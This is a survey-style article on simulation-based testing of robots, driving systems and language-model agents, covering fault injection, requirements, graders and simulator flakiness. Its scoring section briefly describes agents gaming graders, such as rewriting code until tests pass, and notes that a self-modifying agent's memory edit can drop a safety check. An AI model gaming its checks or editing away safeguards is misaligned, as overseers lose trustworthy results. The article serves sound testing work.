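# Simulation-based testing of machine learning systems and self-modifying agents

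## What a simulated test is and which systems it is used on

Simulation-based testing means running a machine-learning system inside software that stands in for the real world and recording whether the system does something it must not do. The software may simulate a street with pedestrians, an airspace with other aircraft, or a company's customer records and the customers who write in. Testers use the method on machines with learned components, such as cars, aircraft and robots. They also use it on agents built from large language models. In these programs, a language model reads a request, calls tools (a database query, a payment, a shell command), reads the results and continues until the job is complete. Some of these agents change themselves as they work, by writing to a memory file or editing their own instructions or code. The version that passed the test may therefore no longer exist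 a week later, a problem that rarely arose with older test methods.

### Why testers simulate

The plainest reason to test in simulation is that real tests can be dangerous. Testers can't send a child into the road to find out whether a car brakes. The harm from language-model agents is less physical but often just as hard to undo. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *OccuBench*, a set of simulated professional tasks, that work in healthcare, finance or energy runs on closed enterprise systems where actions have irreversible consequences.

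Cost is another reason to test in simulation. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite an estimate that a driving system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles on roads to show, with 95% confidence, that it is just 20% safer than the average human. For an agent that serves customers, the costs come from setting up test accounts and keeping the agent's mistakes out of the live database. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating customers, lets testers run large numbers of conversations without doing either.

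Rare events are hard to test on the road because the tester has to wait for them to happen. In a simulator, the tester can create them, for example by having a pedestrian step out from behind a van. The problem gets worse as a system improves. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare.

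A simulator can also run the same scene twice with one thing changed, which is impossible on a real street. For language models the repetition is only approximate, because their output varies from run to run. For that reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends running each task several times.

An alternative to simulated testing is formal verification, which means trying to prove mathematically that no disturbance can cause a failure. The proof requires a tractable model of the system's internals, which is not available for large neural networks with millions or billions of parameters. Corso and colleagues conclude that black-box testing, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, is often the only feasible option for large complex systems. Its drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation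 and in the real setting.

### Where the method came from

The vocabulary comes from engineers who had to get reliable answers out of unreliable computers. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces the concern to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Babbage's calculating engine, advised having separate computers do the same computation by different methods. Parts broke often in the electronic computers of the late 1940s and 1950s, so their builders ran components in pairs and compared the outputs, or in threes and took a vote. In 1967 Avižienis combined these techniques into the idea of a fault-tolerant system, which keeps delivering correct service while part of it is broken. Such a system is hard to check because its recovery mechanisms don't run until something breaks. In fault injection, the tester therefore introduces a fault deliberately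 and records what the system does. A 1985 synthesis by Laprie and a 1992 book settled the terms fault, error and failure, and the book counted deliberate attacks as faults.

Simulation-based testing took the idea of an artificial environment from aviation. Edwin Link built a ground-based trainer for pilots at the end of the 1920s, and later simulators let crews rehearse emergencies that no instructor would start in the air. By 2015 researchers were using simulated flight to test software as well as people. A review by the Stanford AI Lab describes how Lee and colleagues searched simulated encounters for failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had no access to the simulator's state and could control the simulator only through a random seed.

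Developers of driverless cars adopted the idea on a much larger scale. In the years just before Zhong and colleagues wrote, simulators became publicly available that could produce camera images and laser-scanner returns realistic enough to use as input to a complete driving system. These simulators improved quickly. By then, one developer, Waymo, had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

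Environments for language-model agents came last. Hu and colleagues list the early ones by what they imitate: WebArena has working websites, OSWorld a desktop computer, SWE-bench a set of code repositories, and τ-bench the customer-service tools of a shop and an airline. τ-bench also included a simulated customer. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), τ-bench's successors made that customer harder to serve. In UserBench, users reveal their preferences gradually, and in τ²-bench the simulated user also has tools, so both agent and user can alter the environment.

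OccuBench replaces the hand-built environment with a second language model, which simulates a workplace such as a hospital or customs office. The model works from written rules, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on what each part of that state means. At every step, it takes the current state and the agent's tool call and produces a new state and a reply. This makes it easier to add new professions, but the model can make mistakes in the simulation.

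### The parts of a test, and one run

The **system under test** is the model or agent together with the software, tools and memory it runs with. According to Anthropic's guide, evaluating an agent means evaluating both the model and its harness, the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. If a team keeps the model but replaces the harness, it has a new system that the old test results do not cover.

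The **simulated environment** is everything the system interacts with: physics, people, networks, data, and the services its tools call. An agent's refund tool is part of the system, while the imitation payment service it calls is part of the environment. Simulated people are usually part of the environment too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, treats its simulated user this way because the user has no tools, no access to the underlying records, and no view of the checks that decide the score.

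A **scenario** is one specified starting situation and course of events. Zhong and colleagues set out the three levels of detail that driving researchers distinguish. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario gives ranges of values, such as a speed of 10 to 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and it is the only kind that can be run. Scenarios for agents use different kinds of values. The template in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) covers the user's goal, hidden facts about the user, the state of the account at the start and end, the tool calls the agent should make, and the criteria for success.

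A **requirement** is a measurable statement of what the system must or must not do in a run. The **evaluator** is the set of tests, data and scoring code that judges whether the system met the requirement. A good evaluator checks the state of the world rather than relying on the agent's account of it. Anthropic points out that a booking agent's success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, not on whether the agent says the flight is booked. Evaluators can also have defects. In one τ²-bench task about booking a flight, the model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, and the scoring code marked it as a failure.

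In an example with invented numbers, the system under test is a delivery robot's learned driving policy, together with its control software and forward distance sensor. The simulated environment contains a corridor, the robot's physics and a woman standing still. In the scenario, the robot starts 12 metres from her and rolls forward at 1.5 metres per second. The requirement is that it never comes within half a metre of a person.

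The tester begins with a **golden run**, the scenario without any fault. The sensor reading falls steadily, the policy brakes at 6.7 seconds when the reading reaches 2 metres, and the robot halts 1 metre short. The tester then repeats the run with one change: at four seconds, with the woman 6 metres away, the sensor freezes and keeps returning 6. The two runs look identical from outside until 6.7 seconds, when the robot with the frozen sensor fails to brake. At about 7.7 seconds the gap shrinks to half a metre, and the evaluator, which uses true positions from the simulator instead of the sensor reading, records a breach.

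### Faults, and conditions that are merely hard

The frozen sensor is the **fault**. The **error** is the wrong internal state it causes, here a stored distance of 6 metres when the true distance is less. The **failure** is the breach of the requirement. These terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). They are useful because a fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. If the robot had been parked, the frozen reading would have stayed correct and the fault would have been dormant. If the software had compared the reading with the wheels' rotation, it could have detected two metres of travel with no change in distance and stopped the robot. That run would contain a fault and an error but no failure. A tester who records only failures cannot distinguish a robot that detected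 the error from one that happened not to need the sensor.

Which term applies also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The sensor's freeze is a failure to its manufacturer but a fault to the robot's builder, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its job wrongly. A simulated test can detect only breaches of the written requirement, so a harmful run will pass if the requirement does not cover the harm.

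An **adversarial condition** is a difficult situation that a tester or a search program chooses for a system whose components all work. For example, the woman might step out of a doorway two metres ahead of the robot, on a wet floor. **Falsification** is an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaches its requirement. The literature often does not distinguish adversarial conditions from faults. The Stanford AI Lab uses "disturbance" for sensor noise, bad weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and Avižienis and colleagues count a malicious attack as an external fault.

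Injected faults and hard scenarios are worth distinguishing because they call for different repairs. If the robot hits the woman after its sensor freezes, the builder needs a second sensor or a consistency check. If it hits her with all its sensors working, either the driving policy is at fault or no robot could have stopped in time. A run with an injected fault can also be compared with the golden run, in which the system handled the same scene without the fault, while a hard scenario found by search has no such comparison.

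Injected faults are harder to distinguish from adversarial conditions when the system under test is a language-model agent, because everything reaches the agent as text. OccuBench injects faults by adding rules to the prompt of the language model that plays the environment. Some faults are explicit, such as a timeout or a server error. Others are silent, such as a list cut to its first two items or a field returned empty, with no indication of an error. A customer who lies about her identity is an adversarial condition, but both of these kinds of fault count as injected faults, even though they arrive through the environment, because a service the agent depends on has stopped working properly.

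### Frozen, learning and self-modifying systems

The standard mathematics of safety validation assumes that the system under test does not change. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume that the system and environment are fixed and that only disturbances vary. How long a test result remains valid depends on how far a real system departs from this assumption.

A **frozen learned model** changes least after testing. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed in use, so if the surrounding software also stays the same, a test result will still describe the same system a year later. But the conditions in which the model is used may change. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. In data drift, the model receives inputs distributed differently from its training data, as when a robot trained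 on dry floors has to work on wet ones in winter. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, as when a pattern of payments that used to indicate fraud becomes ordinary. Either can make an old failure rate wrong even if the model is unchanged. A vendor may also update a hosted model without changing its name, in which case the model was never frozen.

A **system that keeps learning in use** adjusts itself to new data by a rule its developers wrote. Suppose the delivery robot retunes its braking after every shift. A test result describes the robot as it was on the day of the test, and becomes less accurate with each shift. How quickly this happens depends on the size of the updates and the data behind them. For example, a month in an empty warehouse may teach the robot to brake late. The tester therefore has to test both the current robot and how the learning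 rule would change it over the range of experience it could plausibly have.

A **self-modifying agent** changes its own memory, prompts, tools, code or weights, and its own output determines at least part of the change. Many deployed agents with frozen weights qualify because they keep notes between sessions. A small edit can have a large effect. For example, if a support agent saves the note "refunds under $500 need no identity check", its policy changes even though its weights don't. Strictly, a test result for a self-modifying agent applies only until the next edit. In practice, some edits matter far more than others, but an edit's length doesn't show how much it matters, and an edit may remove the check that made an earlier version safe.

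Under an older engineering rule from Avižienis and colleagues, who had human repairers in mind, every modification made during use counts as maintenance, and maintenance counts as development. Development ends when a system passes its acceptance tests, so the rule, applied literally, requires an agent to repeat acceptance testing each time it rewrites itself. They also say that maintenance, unlike fault tolerance, involves an outside party, such as a repairman or a remote software load. A self-modifying agent has no such party unless its developers add one. They usually add an **update gate**, a rule that decides whether the modified version (the **candidate**) replaces the version now in use (the **incumbent**).

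### Three claims a test can support

Corso and colleagues use x for everything the tester or the world can vary in a run, f(x) for the resulting course of events, and ψ for the set of courses of events that satisfy the requirement. They use this notation to separate tasks that people often confuse.

To claim that **a failure exists**, the tester needs one x for which f(x) lies outside ψ. A single run is enough to establish this, at least in the simulator, if the requirement forbids something. But no finite run can refute a requirement that something good must eventually happen, unless the requirement includes a deadline.

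To claim a failure rate, the tester must estimate the probability that f(x) falls outside ψ when x comes from the **operating distribution**, which describes how often each situation occurs where the system will be used. This takes many runs and, just as important, a defensible account of that distribution.

To claim that one version is better than another, the tester needs the difference between two such rates, measured in the same situations.

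Falsification supplies the first kind of evidence, which is easily mistaken for the second. Suppose a search program makes 1,000 runs and 40 end in collisions. The tester can't infer a 4% collision rate for the robot, or any other rate, from those two numbers, because the program was searching for collisions. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), a set of slides by Lipkis and Agogino from NASA's Ames Research Center, warns that speeding up the search for rare failures may make the probabilities misleading. The tester can correct for this by weighting each run by how likely it is in reality relative to how often the search produced it, but only if both quantities are known. The 40 collisions don't necessarily reveal 40 separate weaknesses either, since falsification methods tend to settle on a single kind of failure, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes.

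A thousand ordinary runs without a collision may justify the claim that collisions are uncommon. They do not show that no conditions cause one, and an opponent who can choose the conditions needs to find only one set that does. It is even harder to interpret a search for failures that finds none. The Stanford AI Lab lists how sure one can then be that the system is safe among the problems that need more work.

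A comparison between two versions of an agent is biased if the scenarios were chosen because one version failed them. Suppose a team searches for failures of the current version, collects 50 scenarios, repairs the agent, and finds that the repaired version fails only 10 of them. The repaired version appears five times better, but even a version that was no better overall would pass some of the 50, and its new failures would be in scenarios the team hadn't searched for. A fair comparison requires choosing scenarios without regard to either version, or searching equally hard for failures of both.

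Anthropic separates tests of what an agent can do well from regression tests, which rerun tasks the agent already handled and should pass nearly every time. Passing the regression tests is evidence that a new version of the agent has kept the abilities they cover, but it does not establish that the new version is better. Even a version that fails half as often as the current one may still fail too often to use.

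## Writing the requirement and building the simulated environment

All three claims depend on a requirement that a program can check, but most requirements don't start out in that form. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in a zone ahead of the car. Its carmaker customers wanted it to detect pedestrians in or near that zone when they were close to the car and there was a risk of collision, but hadn't specified what counted as "close" or a "risk". An earlier team worked with PeVi's engineers to replace those words with three quantities: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between pedestrian and warning zone, and the shortest time to collision if both kept moving as they were. Borg and colleagues then called a run critical if the car came within 1 metre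 of the pedestrian or within 0.5 seconds of hitting them. If PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, they counted a safety violation.

The same runs would produce a different number of failures under different thresholds, so readers need to know who chose the thresholds and why.

### A requirement with a number attached

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines simple comparisons, such as "distance is at least 2", with operators such as "always" (written G) and "eventually" (written F), each with a time window. Suppose the warehouse that uses the delivery robot wants it to stay at least 2 metres from people, rather than the half metre used earlier. For a five-second run, the requirement is G[0,5] (d(t) ≥ 2), where d(t) is the distance to the nearest person at time t.

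Each such formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. For this formula, it is the smallest distance in the run minus 2. Here is a short invented trace:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The smallest distance is 2.3 metres, so the robustness is 0.3 metres and the run passes. If the smallest distance had been 1.6 metres, the robustness would have been −0.4 metres. A search program can use these values to determine which of two passing runs came closer to failing, which it couldn't do with only a pass or fail result.

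To score a more complicated requirement, the tester combines the values of its parts. For "always", the tester takes the minimum over time, and for "eventually", the maximum. For "and", the tester takes the smaller of two values, and for "or", the larger. "If A then B" is treated as "not A, or B". For example, the rule that a robot within 3 metres of someone must slow to below 0.5 m/s within two seconds becomes G[0,3] (d < 3 → F[0,2] v < 0.5). At each moment, the tester takes the larger of d − 3 and the highest value of 0.5 − v over the next two seconds. At 2 seconds, these are −0.3 and 0.2, so the value is 0.2. The value at 3 seconds is also 0.2, and the values at earlier moments are larger, so the robustness of the whole run is 0.2 m/s. If the robot had slowed only to 0.6 m/s, the robustness would have been −0.1 m/s.

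The two margins are in different units, so they need scaling before they can be compared. The distance margin of 0.3 metres is 15% of its threshold and the speed margin of 0.2 m/s is 40% of its own, so the distance rule is tighter. If a tester joins the two requirements with "and" without scaling them, the result is the smaller number, 0.2, which makes the speed rule look tighter. The trace also has only one reading per second, and a robot and a walking person can easily close another 0.3 metres between readings, so the run may have breached the requirement without any reading showing it.

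A numeric threshold can also be looser than the written requirement it replaces. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) required a simulated car to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and measured the smallest gap. But they took their thresholds from earlier studies, which often set them at zero. A car that passes ten centimetres from a cyclist would meet that threshold.

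### A requirement for an agent

Testers usually evaluate an agent that handles refunds by checking the records it has changed, because it doesn't produce a convenient signal like distance. In τ-bench, which takes this approach, a run succeeds if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the task called for, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). A program checks the replies by searching for fixed strings of text.

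Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of headphones, keep the charger from the same order, and know how much money she will get back. The tester writes down how the database should look at the end: the headphones marked for return, $84.50 due to the original card, and every other record unchanged. The replies must also contain "84.50".

This requirement is precise, but it covers only the state of the database at the end of the run. If the agent read out another customer's address, the database would look the same. Anything an agent must never do needs a check on the log of its messages and tool calls, such as a rule that no refund call may come before an identity check.

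### How scoring goes wrong

A grader can pass a failed run, fail a correct one, or reward behaviour that earns the score without doing the job. The grader in the refund example can make all three errors. Its text match rejects a correct answer written as "84 dollars and 50 cents" but accepts a list of several possible amounts. If the shop's policy forbids the refund, the database should end unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets half the credit, or all of it if the task requires no particular text.

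Physical simulators have the same problem. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found a scenario in which a bug let the car drive through a street barrier. The car did this in all ten repetitions, but the simulator's collision sensor reported from zero to five collisions. Anyone who looked only at the count would have thought that the car sometimes avoided the barrier.

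Learned graders, which look at images and decide whether a task succeeded, are convenient but often wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a benchmark of robot manipulation on which the best of thirteen graders reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a grader labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. If a grader labels 77% of each correctly and a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the grader will report about 28 failures, of which only about 8 are real, and miss about 2 others.

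Sometimes the success condition is wrong. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned or that contradicted it, so some of those robots may have done what they were told.

Gaming becomes a danger once something optimises against the grader, such as training, a search over prompts, or an agent that rewrites its own code until the tests pass. It requires no intent, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will also keep whatever exploits a hole in the scoring. Li and colleagues therefore classify graders partly by whether the agent can inspect or query them, and they note that the model that wrote a program often writes the checks for it too. The basic precautions are to store the scoring code and reference answers where the agent can't read or change them, and to score from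 records it can't edit directly.

### Auditing a grader

Testers measure how often a grader is wrong by comparing its verdicts with people's labels. At least two people should label each run using the written requirement, without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. If they often disagree, the requirement is still too vague, and no grader can be accurate until someone clarifies it.

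Which runs the testers label matters more than how many. Suppose a grader reports 100 failures in 2,000 runs, and the testers check those 100 and find that 80 are real. This gives the share of false alarms but not the number of missed failures, which are all among the 1,900 runs the grader passed. So the testers also label a random 300 of those passes and find 6 failures, or 2%. Scaled up to all 1,900, that is 38 missed failures, for a total of about 118. The estimated failure rate is therefore about 6%, compared with the 5% the grader reported, and the grader found only about two thirds of the failures. Because the estimate of missed failures is based on only six cases, its 95% interval is wide, from about 14 to about 82, and the only way to narrow it is to label more passes.

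A few deliberately bad runs are easy to add: an agent that does nothing, one that prints every possible answer, and one that claims success without calling a tool. If any of them passes, the grader needs repair before the audit is worth doing. The audit also goes out of date when the agent is modified, because the new agent may fail in ways the old one never did, and the grader's error rate on those failures is unknown.

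### Environments for machines

In a **physics simulator**, people model the geometry, forces and sensors by hand. At each small step of simulated time, the program updates every object, sends sensor readings to the system under test, and applies the commands it gets back. This gives the tester a lot of control but takes a lot of computing time. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, tends to run slower than real time, and that scenarios took about 13 minutes on average. Setup also takes a lot of time. Borg and colleagues needed a two-month research visit to move PeVi and its tests from one commercial simulator to another.

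The typical error in a simulated environment is an approximate sensor or motion model, which can cause failures unrelated to the system under test. Some errors occur while the scene is being set up. CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed, so a car may pass a crowded-street test on a fairly empty street.

**Reconstructing a scene from a recording** saves most of the manual modelling. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) starts from a single video. It estimates the depth of each pixel, then picks out the objects one at a time, erasing each from the image and filling in what was behind it. For every object, it generates a 3D shape and fits it back into the scene. It then uses a vision-language model to estimate each object's mass and friction, and a physics engine separates any objects that overlap. On 12 scenes, the reconstructions scored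 0.81–0.92, where 1 is perfect, and three minutes of manual tuning per object raised the range to 0.93–0.99. The most likely weakness is the guess at an object's weight, which these scores barely reflect. A video doesn't show whether a jug is full, so a robot that easily lifts the simulated jug may drop the real one.

A **learned video world model** uses no explicit physics. It is a neural network, trained on recordings, that generates the next images from the current one and the robot's action. Developers don't have to build the scene, but they do have to supply the recordings and pay for the training. The model's errors can make the robot look more capable than it is. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, ran robot policies inside two such models, and both gave higher success rates than a conventional simulator did. They suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful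 runs. If so, a world model may show the cup landing in the gripper because it usually did in the training data, and a safety test could miss failures as a result. These models also have gaps in what they represent. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch to the evaluation because earlier benchmarks relied entirely on vision.

**Replaying a log** requires the fewest resources and is at first the most realistic option, because everything in the log happened. But the recorded world can't react to what the new software does. Zhong and colleagues point out that such simulations quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves its recorded path. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind will hit the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Logs therefore suit tests of perception, or of the first second or two after a decision, better than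 tests of a whole manoeuvre.

### Environments for language-model agents

For software agents, the closest thing to a physics simulator is a **container with mock services**. A container is an isolated copy of a computer's software and files, which the tester can reset to the same state before every run. Inside it, the agent has a working shell, a filled database and stand-ins for outside services such as payments. The tester can inspect every record afterwards, which makes graders like the one for the headphones possible. Each mock service takes engineering time to build. The most common error is a mock that returns only the replies its programmer thought of. Real services also respond slowly, reject requests during busy periods, and occasionally complete a payment while reporting that it failed.

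In a second approach, used by OccuBench and ToolEmu, **a language model invents the tool responses**. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, one model plays both the user and the tools while it probes another. A tester can add a new tool in minutes, including one too dangerous to connect, so this approach suits searching for failures across many situations. But the responses can contradict one another. A file the agent deleted at step 3 may reappear at step 20, or a bank balance may change without a transaction. When a run fails, the tester has to read it to see whether the agent made a mistake or the tool did something impossible. A sensible compromise is to keep balances, files and permissions in ordinary code and leave only the free text to the model.

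Finally, a **language model can play the user**, as in τ-bench. This is much cheaper than paying people to talk to the agent, but the agent's score depends on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o) and changed only the simulated customer on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages only three runs, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be pure chance. They can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 is a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in training. Either way, two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents served the same simulated customer. A later section covers how closely simulated customers match real ones.

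### Which details need to be right

How real an environment looks is an incomplete guide to how useful it is for training a robot or planning its actions. Shang and colleagues scored 14 video world models on 16 measures and averaged these into a single video quality score for each model. The score correlated strongly with human ratings (0.825), less with how much a model's videos helped to train a robot policy (0.600), and least with how well the model could plan a robot's actions (0.360).

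The individual measures show where the gap comes from. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, scored 0.68 for image quality and 0.12 for the accuracy of the robot arm's path. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.35 and 0.48. A tester who chose by appearance would therefore pick Wan 2.6, even though it places the arm less accurately. Of the two models used as test environments, CtrlWorld also produced results closer to the conventional simulator's.

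The two lower correlations are rough, though, because Shang and colleagues report training and planning results for only six of the models. Those six exclude Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1, the most polished ones. They also measured success in simulation instead of on real robots, and their overall score includes the accuracy of the arm's path as well as how the video looks. The finding is still good evidence that a single score for video quality, even one that people agree with, is a poor guide to choosing a test environment.

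A simulation needs to reproduce accurately whatever affects the decisions of the system being tested. The colour of a wall is irrelevant to a robot that steers by a distance sensor but may matter a great deal to one that steers by camera. An agent that calls a payment service directly needs the real error codes, and realistic delays if it gives up after ten seconds, but not a realistic web page. Testers can find out which details matter by changing them one at a time and checking whether the system acts differently. If a robot's decisions change when the simulated floor friction varies within its plausible range, testers should measure the friction of the real floor.

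### When the same test gives different results

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. Simulated tests should not be flaky, and the usual safeguard is a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices a program makes. With the same seed, a simulated pedestrian steps out at the same moment in every run.

A seed controls only the randomness that programmers add deliberately. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this from unintentional variation. Parallel tasks may finish in a different order, rounding errors may add up differently, and some code may depend on the computer's clock instead of simulated time. CARLA also runs on a game engine, and game engines may prioritise smooth graphics over exact repetition. The system under test can add randomness too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky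 Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search inside a perfectly repeatable simulator, and a mobile robot whose runs vary because of the infrastructure around it.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, using a driving model with fixed weights and controlled randomness. In 40 of them (31%), the number of safety violations differed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles varied most. In one scenario, the car met another at a junction and, depending on the run, crossed safely, got stuck, hit the other car, or got stuck and then hit both that car and a motorcycle. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in position had grown into different decisions. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, but those tests used a different driving model and included no pedestrians or cyclists.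 The study also used an old version of CARLA, and a later release is described as more repeatable.

Amini and colleagues also ran each scenario ten times, in five combinations of simulator and driving software, and counted the scenarios that both passed and failed. The share ranged from 1% for keeping to a lane on an empty road to 74% for keeping a distance from other vehicles in the simulator BeamNG. Simplifying a scenario therefore makes it more repeatable, but partly by removing the traffic that the test was about.

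Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes doing so for 1% to 5% of tests. Amini and colleagues found evidence against this practice. They watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios and found only one with physically impossible runs, in which the streets disappeared. In the others, the car really had become unstable or made a slightly different choice. If a car hits a cyclist in three runs out of ten, discarding the scenario as flaky would hide a real problem.

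The better response is to run each scenario several times. When Amini and colleagues ran each BeamNG scenario ten times and kept the worst result, they found 669 scenarios with lane violations, against 240 when they ran each scenario once. The worst result shows that a scenario can fail but not how often, because a scenario that fails once in ten runs counts the same as one that always fails. To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs the fraction of runs that failed. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator before the main tests with at least 30 scenarios and 10 runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Without this check, a difference between one faulty run and one golden run may be only noise.

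### When two simulators disagree

A second simulator might reveal an error that the first makes every time, which repeating the test can't do. Borg and colleagues ran PeVi in two commercial products, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a very simple scene with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. An automated search found dangerous scenarios in both simulators, but when they transferred scenarios from one to the other, the safety violations and the movements of the car and pedestrian differed notably. Only one conclusion about PeVi's weaknesses held in both simulators: it was likely to breach its requirement when the car was travelling faster than 72 km/h. A team using only one of the products would have listed more weaknesses, without being able to tell which were caused by the simulator.

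Testers can use the disagreement by reporting a failure only if both simulators produce it. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tried this with two open-source simulators and found that the combination predicted failures better than either did alone. The failures it predicted were those of a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a small physical car, so the result does not yet show that the combination predicts failures on a real road. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also proposes using agreement to reduce flakiness, on the grounds that a result two simulators share is less likely to be an accident of either.

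The rule discards a real failure whenever one of the simulators can't reproduce it. If only one simulator models wet roads properly, the other will never reproduce the skids found there. It is reasonable to require agreement before blaming the system under test, but when a failure appears in only one simulator, someone still needs to find out why the other didn't show it.

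## Injecting faults and measuring what follows

Once a test gives repeatable results and its grader is reliable, the tester can inject faults. Any difference from the golden run that exceeds the usual variation between runs is then an effect of the fault.

### One injection, step by step

Suppose an agent handles refunds and looks up the price of each order with a tool. One injection takes six steps:

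1. Choose a fault model, which means the kind of defect and its severity. Here, the tool returns a believable but wrong price.
2. Choose where the fault occurs, when it starts and how long it lasts. Here, it affects only the first price lookup.
3. Make the golden run, in which the agent refunds $84.50.
4. Run the same scenario again with the fault and nothing else changed.
5. Check in the log that the fault actually reached the system.
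6. Compare the two runs and classify the outcome.

Four classes cover most outcomes:

| Outcome | Delivery robot with a frozen distance sensor | Refund agent given a wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | Detects the freeze from its wheel rotation and delivers as usual | Checks the price against the receipt and refunds $84.50 |
| Degraded | Stops in the corridor and calls for help | Passes the case to a person, and the refund arrives a day late |
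| Silently wrong | Stops at the wrong door and logs a completed delivery | Refunds $48.50 and closes the case |
| Hazardous | Comes within half a metre of a person | Pays out $8,450 without asking anyone |

A run that fits two classes belongs in the worse one. Classifying crashes takes some judgement. An agent that stops with an error message has only degraded, but driving software that stops while the car is moving at 100 km/h is a hazard.

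Testers can easily forget the fifth step. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between cooperating language-model agents. Of the 16,200 faults they scheduled, 318 never took effect because the run ended first, so they excluded those runs. Counting these faults as masked would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

The golden run should also pass through the injection software, set to change nothing. Otherwise, a delay that the software adds could look like an effect of the fault. Zhou and colleagues did their golden runs this way, and the injector described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has a null setting for this.

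Runs without injected faults also vary, so Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, made 50 of these "golden runs" for each driving scenario and treated the extremes as the limits of normal behaviour. With Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, 46% of the runs with a corrupted steering angle went outside those limits, compared with 7% of the runs with a corrupted throttle.

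For pass-or-fail tasks, Zhou and colleagues look only at scenarios where the golden run succeeded and report the share that fail with the fault. If an agent passes 90 of 100 scenarios without the fault and fails 27 of those 90 with it, the loss is 30%. Repeated golden runs show how many of the 27 might have failed by chance.

Whether an agent recovers from a fault can depend on when the fault occurs. In one group of website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool result while the agent was still browsing. In 82 of 110 runs, the agent later obtained another copy of the table it needed, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When they instead deleted the message that delivered the finished evidence, after browsing had ended, all 110 runs failed.

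The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive camera frames in NVIDIA's driving software, and the car sped up and then braked to compensate. In an Apollo run, a fault lasting the same number of frames came so late that the car could not stop.

### Fault models by layer

At the lowest layer, a stray particle or a marginal circuit can flip a bit from 0 to 1. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flipped weight stays wrong until the system reloads the model, but a flipped activation (an intermediate result inside the network) normally disappears when the next input arrives.

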